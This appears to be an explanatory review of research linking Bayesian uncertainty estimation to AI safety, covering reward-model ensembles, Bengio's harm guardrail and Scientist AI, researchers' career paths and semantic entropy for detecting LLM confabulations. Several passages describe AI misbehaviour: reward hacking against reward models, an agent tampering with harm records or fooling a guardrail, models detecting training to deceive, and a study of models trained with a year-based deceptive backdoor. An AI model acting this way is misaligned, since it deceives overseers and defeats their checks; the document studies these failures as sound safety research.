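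The imitator may do far better than the bound in practice. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. This was possible because the models consisted of twelve independent parts, each with three possible values. The simulation also satisfied the theory's main assumption, that one of the imitator's hypotheses is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real person, and that they have no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, which depends on the unknown prior probability of the truth.

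### Ensembles of reward models

Meanwhile, companies had begun training language models on a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model may find answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem called reward hacking. Engineers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, but the penalty also limits real improvement. Uncertainty estimates offered a way to apply a penalty only where the reward model might be wrong.

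Collecting 100,000 human comparisons at five minutes each takes about four years of full-time work. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to reduce this by asking people only about the most informative pairs. At DeepMind, they trained ensembles of reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts and looked for pairs on which the members disagreed. This first attempt was discouraging, because after 4,096 comparisons the models trained on these pairs were no more accurate than models trained on random ones.

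To find out why, Gleave and Irving used labels generated by another model, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The overall probabilities were well calibrated, so checking calibration alone would not have exposed the problem. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike. Ordinary deep ensembles train every network from scratch, but each of these reward models began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new final layer.

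Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success. Working at Cambridge and University College London, they compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that an ensemble gives to one answer: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2$$

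where $\bar R$ is the average score. Suppose three reward models score three answers. Answer A is sound, B fools two of the models, and C fools all three.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the choice is between A and B, the average picks B, while the other two rules pick A. If C is available, all three pick C.

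Coste and colleagues tested the rules with five reward models. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and they used its scores to measure the true quality of answers. They also ran tests with a quarter of the labels reversed at random, to imitate the disagreement between real judges. Best-of-n sampling generates many answers to a question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when they were noisy. Quality never began to fall as the number of answers grew when they used the two cautious rules, but with noisy labels it did fall when they averaged the scores.

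When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but eliminated it only when they added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results may seem to conflict with Gleave and Irving's because the tests were different. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on ordinary pairs of summaries. Picking the highest-scoring of 12,500 answers tends to select those on which a reward model is badly wrong, and even similar models may disagree visibly on such answers. The artificial judge also made the test easier for ensembles. Its errors came from reversing labels at random, and different models can fit such errors differently. Real judges share biases, such as a liking for long answers, which every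 member of an ensemble can learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with human preferences. They also followed up Gleave and Irving's suspicion by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, and each was used to make five reward models. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for judging summaries were almost equally accurate on familiar data, at about 71%. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose differently more than half the time.

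Combining such scores requires a correction. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two answers to the same question, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that question without affecting its accuracy. If one member of the ensemble scores every answer to a question ten points lower than the others, the lowest score always comes from that member, and the ensemble behaves like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

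Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretrained models. On the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by best-of-n sampling above the original model's summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for the choice, 87.3% with an ensemble made from one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble made from five. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as the more cautious rules, so these results favoured pessimism less than those of Coste and colleagues.

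Even the most varied ensembles behaved like the three models scoring answer C, in that every member rewarded the changes that training produced. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% to roughly 50%, although lists were as common among the answers people had rejected as among those they had preferred. Training for good summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the original. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors.

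Eisenstein and colleagues say this happens because training pushes answers far from the human comparisons, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. As with the driving networks, disagreement between the models doesn't reveal an error they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way.

Later work has refined the rules without removing this limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for the cautious score of an answer:

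$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\kappa}\right]$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards $r$, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A very large $\kappa$ gives the average score, and a very small one gives the lowest. For intermediate values, a truncated version of the formula gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. Engineers who had chosen between these rules by trial and error had therefore been making different assumptions about $\kappa$. For answer B, the result is 5.3 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 2.1 when $\kappa$ is 1. For answer C, it is 9 for any $\kappa$.

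*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that is unlike the language model's typical answers, whether or not several reward models agree about it. This could catch answer C if C is strange enough, but it would also penalise an unusually good answer. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model more conservatively on a fixed dataset, which keeps it closer to its starting point, can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from its own answers.

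### A bound on the probability of harm

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, took up the worst-case approach. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. Cohen had moved to Berkeley by then, but other co-authors were at Edinburgh, Imperial College London and Oxford.

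They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One unknown member is right. Taking the average of their estimates could be dangerous if that member is in the minority, while always deferring to the most alarmed member would block nearly everything. So they weight each theory by its posterior probability and look for one that is both plausible and alarming. Let $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ be the set of theories that pass the test the imitator used, with the same threshold $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at every moment and for every action $x$,

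$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

Suppose there are three theories, with these posterior probabilities:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average risk is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail includes only the first two theories and puts the risk at no more than 0.20. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also includes the third, and the bound rises to 0.90. If the true theory's prior probability is one in a million and the guarantee has to hold with 99% probability, $\alpha$ must be below one in a hundred million. Many very improbable theories can then each be enough to block an action.

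Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the simulation "exploded" if a reward was too high, to represent cases where profit conflicts with safety. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but also rejected almost every action. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, and sometimes worse. The simulation had only 1,024 hypotheses, one of which was true, so it gives little reason to expect the guardrail to balance safety and usefulness well in the real world.

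They also considered an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Under one theory, the data show whether harm occurred, and under another, only whether someone recorded it. The two theories agree until the first act of tampering, so earlier evidence can't separate them. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories and can block the attempt if tampering counts as harm under the first. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the protection comes from not discarding a hypothesis just because another fits the data equally well.

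Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to calculate the posteriors, and how to assign a probability to a harm described in ordinary language. They also ask how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates the bound. An agent might otherwise learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe, which would be a form of reward hacking directed at the guardrail.

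### Scientist AI

Bengio made the guardrail part of a larger plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers would build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it, instead of building agents and trying to control them. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue the plan, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

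The central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and separate controls would decide whether to allow it. Two features of the Predictor's training aim to prevent it from having goals. Under consequence-invariant training, its score must not depend on what its predictions cause to happen, so training does not reward a forecast for making itself come true. Epistemic contextualisation labels the training text to distinguish facts from people's claims. The Predictor should then learn that a person wrote that the earth is flat, without learning to write such things itself.

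The most developed theory is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio that includes researchers at Oxford. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced it in July as a formal safety case. The argument is that if training drives the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, its predictions will be calibrated and cautious, and the constraints that make it accurate will also make coordinated deception difficult. The guarantees cover goals that arise inside the Predictor, but they don't stop anyone from connecting it to an agent and using its forecasts to pursue a harmful goal.

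This is a more ambitious answer to Carey's objection than the off-switch game was, because the Predictor has no reward function over the world for a programmer to get wrong. But the approach relies on a large neural network approximating a posterior well, including on questions unlike any in its training data. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning had struggled to achieve this for image classifiers, and a safety case for the ideal Predictor doesn't show how closely a trained one will approximate it.

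In November 2026 Be Giant still described the guardrail as something researchers were building, so the published achievements are mainly design and theory. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that summer that LawZero was building its model on statements known to be true or false. Another paper on LawZero's list of research treats dropout as a possible hazard. Engineers have used dropout mainly during training, so a model that could detect it might be able to tell that it was being trained, and deceptive alignment requires that knowledge.

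## Researchers who moved from uncertainty to AI safety, and their reasons

Several people whose research on uncertainty appears above went on to work on AI safety. Farquhar joined DeepMind's safety team, Gleave runs an alignment non-profit, and Gal became research director of a British government team that examines advanced AI for dangers. Most of those whose earlier interests are on record already cared about AI safety when they chose a Bayesian research topic or group, and some came to doubt that the topic would help.

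### Hobbhahn's doubts

The fullest discussion of that choice took place in January 2022 on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats advanced AI as a major risk. In *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) explained that he had started a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning because he thought it relevant to AI safety, but now thought this unlikely. Hobbhahn trained in Germany, so his case is evidence about the idea rather than the British groups, although he later co-founded Apollo Research, a safety lab in London.

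The Bayesian framework had attracted him because it is general enough to describe phenomena in neuroscience, economics and medicine, so he thought it might scale up to something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He was also drawn to quantified uncertainty because it seemed useful for alignment. It might show where a model's predictions were unreliable, or let designers build in constraints through the prior.

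After about a year of research, he doubted both. The most powerful AI seemed likely to come from very large neural networks, and making those Bayesian took a lot of computation. The uncertainty estimates were not very good, and simple ensembles often did as well or better. The Bayesian version of a new kind of model also tended to arrive years after the model itself, which he considered far too late for safety.

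Hobbhahn's last doubt was that measuring how misaligned a system is would not make it any less misaligned. This argument is slightly too strong, because a developer with a trustworthy measurement could at least keep the system switched off. But the methods he was studying measure only uncertainty about predictions, not misalignment.

Hobbhahn also listed ways Bayesian methods might still help, including uncertainty about rewards, learning from human preferences, and expressing a safety rule as a strong prior that heavily penalises a model for crossing some threshold. He pointed out that somebody would still have to translate "don't do the bad thing" into a probability distribution. Data can also overwhelm a prior. If the prior favours keeping the rule by a thousand to one, but each training example favours breaking it by two to one, ten examples are enough to cancel the prior. A prior probability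 of zero for breaking the rule would never change, even if the rule turned out to be wrong.

### The replies

Farquhar, then a research fellow at Oxford, replied the same day that he had begun his doctorate in Bayesian deep learning "with exactly the same reasoning" and shared the doubts about its relevance to long-term safety. He still thought the subject could be worth studying. Language models were remarkable in 2022, but deep reinforcement learning had been remarkable before them, and he suspected that AGI would need more than an extension of current methods, though he acknowledged that people he respected disagreed. He also thought that fashionable topics quickly became crowded, so it was good for safety researchers to work on different things.

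His theoretical defence was that probability describes the correct way to learn from evidence, even if the existing approximations have serious flaws. He thought understanding approximate inference would remain a useful guide, because many of the ways AGI could go wrong involve dangerous mistakes in generalisation. On careers, he said that a doctorate teaches someone to do research and that few people stay with its topic afterwards. He expected knowledge of statistics to last, unlike experience with the best systems of 2022, which would soon go out of date.

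Farquhar was already trying to apply ideas from Bayesian deep learning to AI safety. He doubted that anyone could align a system exactly, much as nobody can carry out exact Bayesian inference in a large network. He therefore studied what makes an approximation to inference well or badly defined, hoping to learn the same about approximate alignment. He also wanted better ways to search for dangerous failures. Methods such as BALD have to score every candidate example, which is impossible for a model that accepts 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, because it has $10^{80}$ possible inputs.

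Mark van der Wilk, who trained at Cambridge and still worked on Bayesian methods, agreed that they did not have much to offer at the time. He thought the approximations worked poorly and that people were applying them where ordinary deep learning already did well, to tasks with plenty of data and no decisions to make. He also thought the largest advances came from posing a problem in a new way that opened up huge amounts of data, and that people who have just done so use the easiest tool, which is seldom Bayesian inference. He expected Bayesian inference to give deep learning new abilities beyond uncertainty estimates in the long run, but admitted he might be wrong. For immediate results, he recommended problems in which a system gathers data, acts on them and learns from the outcome, such as choosing the next experiment in an industrial process.

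Van der Wilk thought that finding the right question was a difficulty particular to alignment. In his view, failures were rare in the simple tests of the time, so researchers had little to work on, whatever their methods. He advised Hobbhahn, if this was mistaken, to pick one failure and try to solve it without caring whether the solution was Bayesian.

Vanessa Kosoy made the most direct argument for uncertainty, pointing out that one class of alignment proposals relies on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors. For example, the imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda requests help when its plausible models disagree. Kosoy added that explicit control over the prior might be important for encoding the assumptions a system needs to learn human values. Hobbhahn's objection that measuring a problem does not solve it has little force against threshold-based designs, because the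 system acts on its uncertainty. His practical objections remain, since a threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to.

Another participant asked whether making AI more Bayesian would be among the best uses of a head start of several years, if safety researchers had one. A head start would address the complaint that Bayesian methods arrive late, but not the complaint that they solve the wrong problem.

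### Fewer than one researcher in a hundred

Hobbhahn later collected the replies in a longer overview, with feedback from Farquhar. He recommended that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers work on Bayesian machine learning, a judgement for which he offered no calculation. He saw the work as a hedge that would become more valuable if larger networks no longer generalised better and a more explicitly Bayesian approach replaced them.

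By then his main objection was more about substance than cost. He worried about goal misgeneralisation, and wanted researchers to make goals carry over to new conditions before working on abilities. He thought most academic research on robustness dealt with abilities. The floor-clearing robot in the first section shows why the order matters. If engineers taught it to recognise bags in poor light before correcting its goal, it would throw more of them away.

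He expected the greatest long-run dangers to come from deception and from unintended goals that form inside a model during training. To address these, he preferred interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. He also doubted that guarantees about the parts of a system would extend to the whole. A future AI might combine several networks, and the combination might not be properly Bayesian even if each network was on its own task.

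One of Hobbhahn's own experiments had also been discouraging. He and a master's student tried to combine neural networks with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, hoping the result would be easier to understand. The hybrids were hard to train reliably and not much easier to interpret, though the pair tried only two designs, so this is weak evidence. Hobbhahn still valued his training, and found basic Bayesian statistics surprisingly useful for forecasting progress in AI.

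### What they had done before

Farquhar's career fits the account he gave on the forum. He worked in technology policy, including AI policy, before joining Gal's Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. He had also worked on start-ups in the effective altruism community since 2012. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022. In MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*, a profile for a research training programme, he says his main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm from catastrophically bad outcomes of AGI. ML Anthology's *Farquhar, Sebastian* lists work on Bayesian neural networks in 2023 and on reward hacking in 2025, a problem that Gal had left to others when he defined safety.

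Zac Kenton also came to the group from safety research. Kenton's *About me* lists a doctorate in string theory and cosmology, a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a postdoctoral position with Gal, and then a post in AI safety at DeepMind. Before starting his doctorate in 2019, Sören Mindermann had worked on inferring rewards and spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to OATML's *Sören Mindermann*. He later became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, which was backed by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. The *Sören Mindermann* page at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, lists a 2026 statement on global priorities for safety research among his publications.

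Jan Brauner trained as a doctor before turning to machine learning. OATML's *Jan Brauner* lists Cancer Research UK and a scholarship programme at the Future of Humanity Institute as funders of his doctorate with Gal. Much of his doctoral work used Bayesian statistics to estimate how well measures such as closing schools had slowed COVID-19. This is very different from studying uncertainty in neural networks, so he is part of the Oxford group's history more than the history of its best-known methods.

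Brauner and Mindermann co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and proposed a plan that combined technical research with regulation. Their starting point was the speed of progress. In *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems*, Brauner (2024) gave British policymakers the example of GPT-2, a language model that in 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

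Brauner also contributed to a study in which he and researchers at Anthropic trained language models to deceive. Some models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Experiments like this produced the concrete failures that van der Wilk had found lacking two years earlier.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied Bayesian neural networks under Rasmussen at Cambridge. As a student he already listed the value alignment problem among his interests on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's website, and talks.cam's *Adrià Garriga Alonso* lists several talks on learning human values and avoiding side effects. After his doctorate he studied the inner workings of neural networks, first at Redwood Research and then at FAR.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. MATS's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* now describes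 him as independent. Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, had also worked with Ghahramani at Cambridge, according to a Foresight Institute profile.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, Garriga-Alonso argues that a superhuman AI will clearly understand human values, but that nobody knows how to train it to pursue them. This is his stated reason for working on safety, and it has little to do with the problem Bayesian deep learning was meant to address, which is that systems can know too little about the situation they are in.

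Lewis Smith is a better example of a move from uncertainty into safety. OATML's *Lewis Smith* lists his interests as reliability, robustness and Bayesian methods, and his earlier degree was in physics. His papers from 2018 to 2020 in ML Anthology's *Smith, Lewis* are about uncertainty. By 2024 he was working on the interpretability of language models with Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He may have cared about safety all along without mentioning it in a short profile.

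Mrinank Sharma, a doctoral student elsewhere in Oxford, wrote about Bayesian neural networks with Farquhar and about COVID-19 with Brauner and Mindermann. He joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from 2025. He left in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He told colleagues that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that he wanted work that better reflected his values.

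### Gal in government

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its *First progress report* that Gal would be its research director while keeping his post at Oxford. The British government had set up the Taskforce to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so that companies would not be the only ones assessing their own products. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department that housed it employed one researcher with experience of such systems. David Krueger, who led a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the Taskforce's research.

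The Taskforce introduced Gal as a leader in machine learning and did not mention uncertainty. His Oxford college, Christ Church, did mention his award-winning work on Bayesian deep learning in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023). That work had probably earned him much of the reputation that made him a candidate, but the new job was about other problems.

According to OATML's page *Yarin Gal*, Gal founded the Taskforce's Safeguards team and is now an expert adviser to its successor, the AI Security Institute. The institute's own page, *Yarin Gal*, still listed him as research director in May 2026, so one of the two pages is probably out of date. It is also slightly unclear who founded the team, because OATML's *Xander Davies* describes Davies as the founder and leader of the institute's adversarial machine learning team, known as Safeguards Analysis.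 The two accounts may refer to different stages of the same team.

Unlike the researchers above, Davies was already working on AI safety when he began a doctorate with Gal in 2024. He had founded a student AI safety group at Harvard and helped to set up the government institute.

### The people who did not move

These are all careers of people who ended up in safety, so they cannot show that research on uncertainty leads people there. A fairer test would start with everyone who did the research. OATML's *Group Members* lists 15 former doctoral students, plus Farquhar separately as an associate. At least four of these 16 (Farquhar, Smith, Brauner and Mindermann) went on to safety research or policy. There may be more, because the list does not include what people did after leaving the group.

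Some are also hard to classify. OATML's page on Tim G. J. Rudner lists both Bayesian deep learning and AI safety among his interests. According to OATML's *News*, he published a series of introductions to AI safety for non-experts in 2021 and joined New York University in 2022. He continued to test Bayesian methods there, so he combined the two subjects rather than moving from one to the other. Aidan Gomez, another of the 16, co-founded the language model company Cohere and became its chief executive.

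Even a complete count would need a comparison group. If a quarter of the students in a group with no interest in Bayesian methods had also gone into safety, the topic would not explain their choice. *People*, from Oxford's Department of Statistics, covers another group with strong Bayesian interests and lists many former members who went to Google DeepMind or Apple. Most are listed only as research scientists, so it is unclear whether they work on safety.

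The forum exchange has a similar bias. Readers of an effective altruism forum were likely to care about AI risk already, and a Bayesian researcher who had never thought about AGI had no reason to reply. Funding may also have influenced who came to Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute supported Brauner, and Clare Lyle, another of Gal's students, won a five-year fellowship in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. Such money allowed people interested in safety to take doctorates in ordinary machine learning, including in Gal's group.

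### From uncertainty to misuse

The Oxford group's idea of safety also changed. OATML's *AI safety and AI for Good* page lists 39 publications. Many of the later preprints have no date there, so some of the years used for the table below are estimates.

| Subject | 2018–2022 | 2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, calibration and reliability | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Misuse and security | 1 | 0 | 13 |
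| AI for good, policy and other subjects | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom row includes satellite images of floods, galaxy classification and an art project about dance, as well as both versions of the paper on extreme risks by Brauner, Mindermann and others. A total for the whole page would therefore be a poor measure of safety research. The other two rows show a clear change. The early uncertainty papers include the retinal scan benchmark and focal loss, and the only two from recent years are about women's health.

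Much of the newer work is about safeguards, measures to stop people using AI to cause harm. One project with Gal as senior author tested a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, and the resulting models were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Gal told Christ Church, Oxford, in 2025 that protecting open-weight models remained a "massive challenge". Another project, AgentHarm, tests whether AI agents refuse 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories.

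Misuse differs from both the mistakes that Gal wrote about in 2016 and the misaligned goals that worried Hobbhahn. A model that helps a criminal may interpret the request correctly and do exactly what its user wants, with justified confidence. The group's earlier research on adversarial images also dealt with people trying to defeat the system, but uncertainty estimates were mostly meant for users who would welcome a warning.

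The authors changed along with the subject. Davies co-wrote 11 of the 13 recent papers on misuse and security, and Gal co-wrote nine. Apart from Gal, only three people who worked on the ten early uncertainty papers also worked on any of the 13, all on a single paper about making models forget dangerous knowledge. The new agenda therefore seems to have come mainly from Gal's work in government and the people he met there, and much less from uncertainty researchers changing their minds.

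The group also continued to work on uncertainty. Gal's publication list includes recent papers on Bayesian last layers, on choosing which human preferences to collect, and on uncertainty in the reward models that check mathematical reasoning. None of them is on the safety page, although the last is partly about reward hacking. Lin Li, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, has worked on both subjects. Li helped develop a medical question-answering system that declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. Li and Gal also won a $371,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to make the safeguards of language models harder to bypass, according to *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*, from Oxford's Department of Computer Science.

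## Uncertainty in large language models, 2022 to 2026

Gal's group developed its early methods for networks that choose a label from a fixed list or predict a number, whereas a large language model writes text. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, picks one, and repeats. The result can be fluent and false, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each date looked certain on its own, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

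### Too many weights and too many wordings

A deep ensemble needs several separately trained networks, and training even one large language model is very expensive. For *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar worked at Oxford with models of up to 30 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, an ensemble of five models that size would take up 300 gigabytes. The three researchers expected an ensemble to improve their results, but thought that training several models would often cost too much. They also considered the leading models too large for efficient approximate Bayesian inference.

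They therefore used one unmodified model and sampled several answers to each question. This method keeps the entropy calculation from Bayesian deep learning but drops the posterior over weights, so it can detect uncertainty only through the randomness of the model's output.

Language also causes a difficulty that image classifiers, with their mutually exclusive labels, don't have. Different outputs can mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in answer to a question about the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model produces three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats (units based on natural logarithms, each equal to 1.44 bits). If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Adding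 the first two probabilities before calculating the entropy reduces it to 0.33.

The length of an answer distorts the calculation too, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if both mean the same thing. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. This correction has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification.

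### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues called their measure semantic entropy. To calculate it, a program samples several answers to a question, typically ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but not the reverse, so a strict judge would put them in different groups. A second language model makes these judgements, and the program only has to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand and found 93% to 96% correct, depending on the dataset.

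The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers to question $x$ that have meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. In that case one can use the share of sampled answers in each group, a version known as discrete semantic entropy. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, it is

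$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

| Ten sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten wordings of the right answer | 0 |
| Ten wordings of the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Groups of seven, two and one | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

A system can refuse to answer, or warn the user, when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The method's main limitation, shown in the second row of the table, is that it measures only whether the answers agree, so it can miss a false answer that the model gives consistently.

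Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and on questions about a supplied passage. For trivia, the ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong, and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the meanings gave 0.79, so most of the signal came from grouping the samples by meaning. On the passage questions, which the model answered correctly more often, semantic entropy scored 0.77 and counting scored 0.66.

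### The experiments in *Nature*

In June 2024 *Nature* published a larger study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, on 400 test questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and primary-school arithmetic. Some come with passages that contain the answers, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

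They compared semantic entropy with three alternatives. Naive entropy is calculated from the probabilities of the exact wordings, regardless of meaning. P(True) involves showing the model several of its own answers, asking it whether the main one is true, and measuring the probability that it responds "true". Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

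| Method | AUROC, average of 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

A score of 0.79 means that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one about four times in five, so semantic entropy is a useful but not dependable sign of error. Its scores were consistent across model families and sizes, ranging from 0.78 to 0.81. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem that semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so it might match semantic entropy on models more capable than those tested, which all date from 2023.

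The grouping sometimes went wrong. Asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others. The program treated these as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

### Which errors the method leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They do not say that it detects hallucinations in general. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, even though the instructions are identical.

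They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions, as well as systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They think these have different causes and need different remedies. A model that told the same lie ten times would have a semantic entropy of zero, and Kuhn and colleagues had already written in 2023 that their method does not protect against deception.

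The AUROC of 0.79, however, covers all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that the method is not meant to catch. Suppose that every arbitrary error had higher entropy than every right answer, and that consistent errors had the same distribution of entropy as right answers. If a share $c$ of the errors were consistent, the AUROC would be $1 - c/2$, so a score of 0.79 would mean that 42% of the errors were consistent. The real share may be lower, since some of the shortfall from 1 must come from right answers that vary and from mistakes in grouping.

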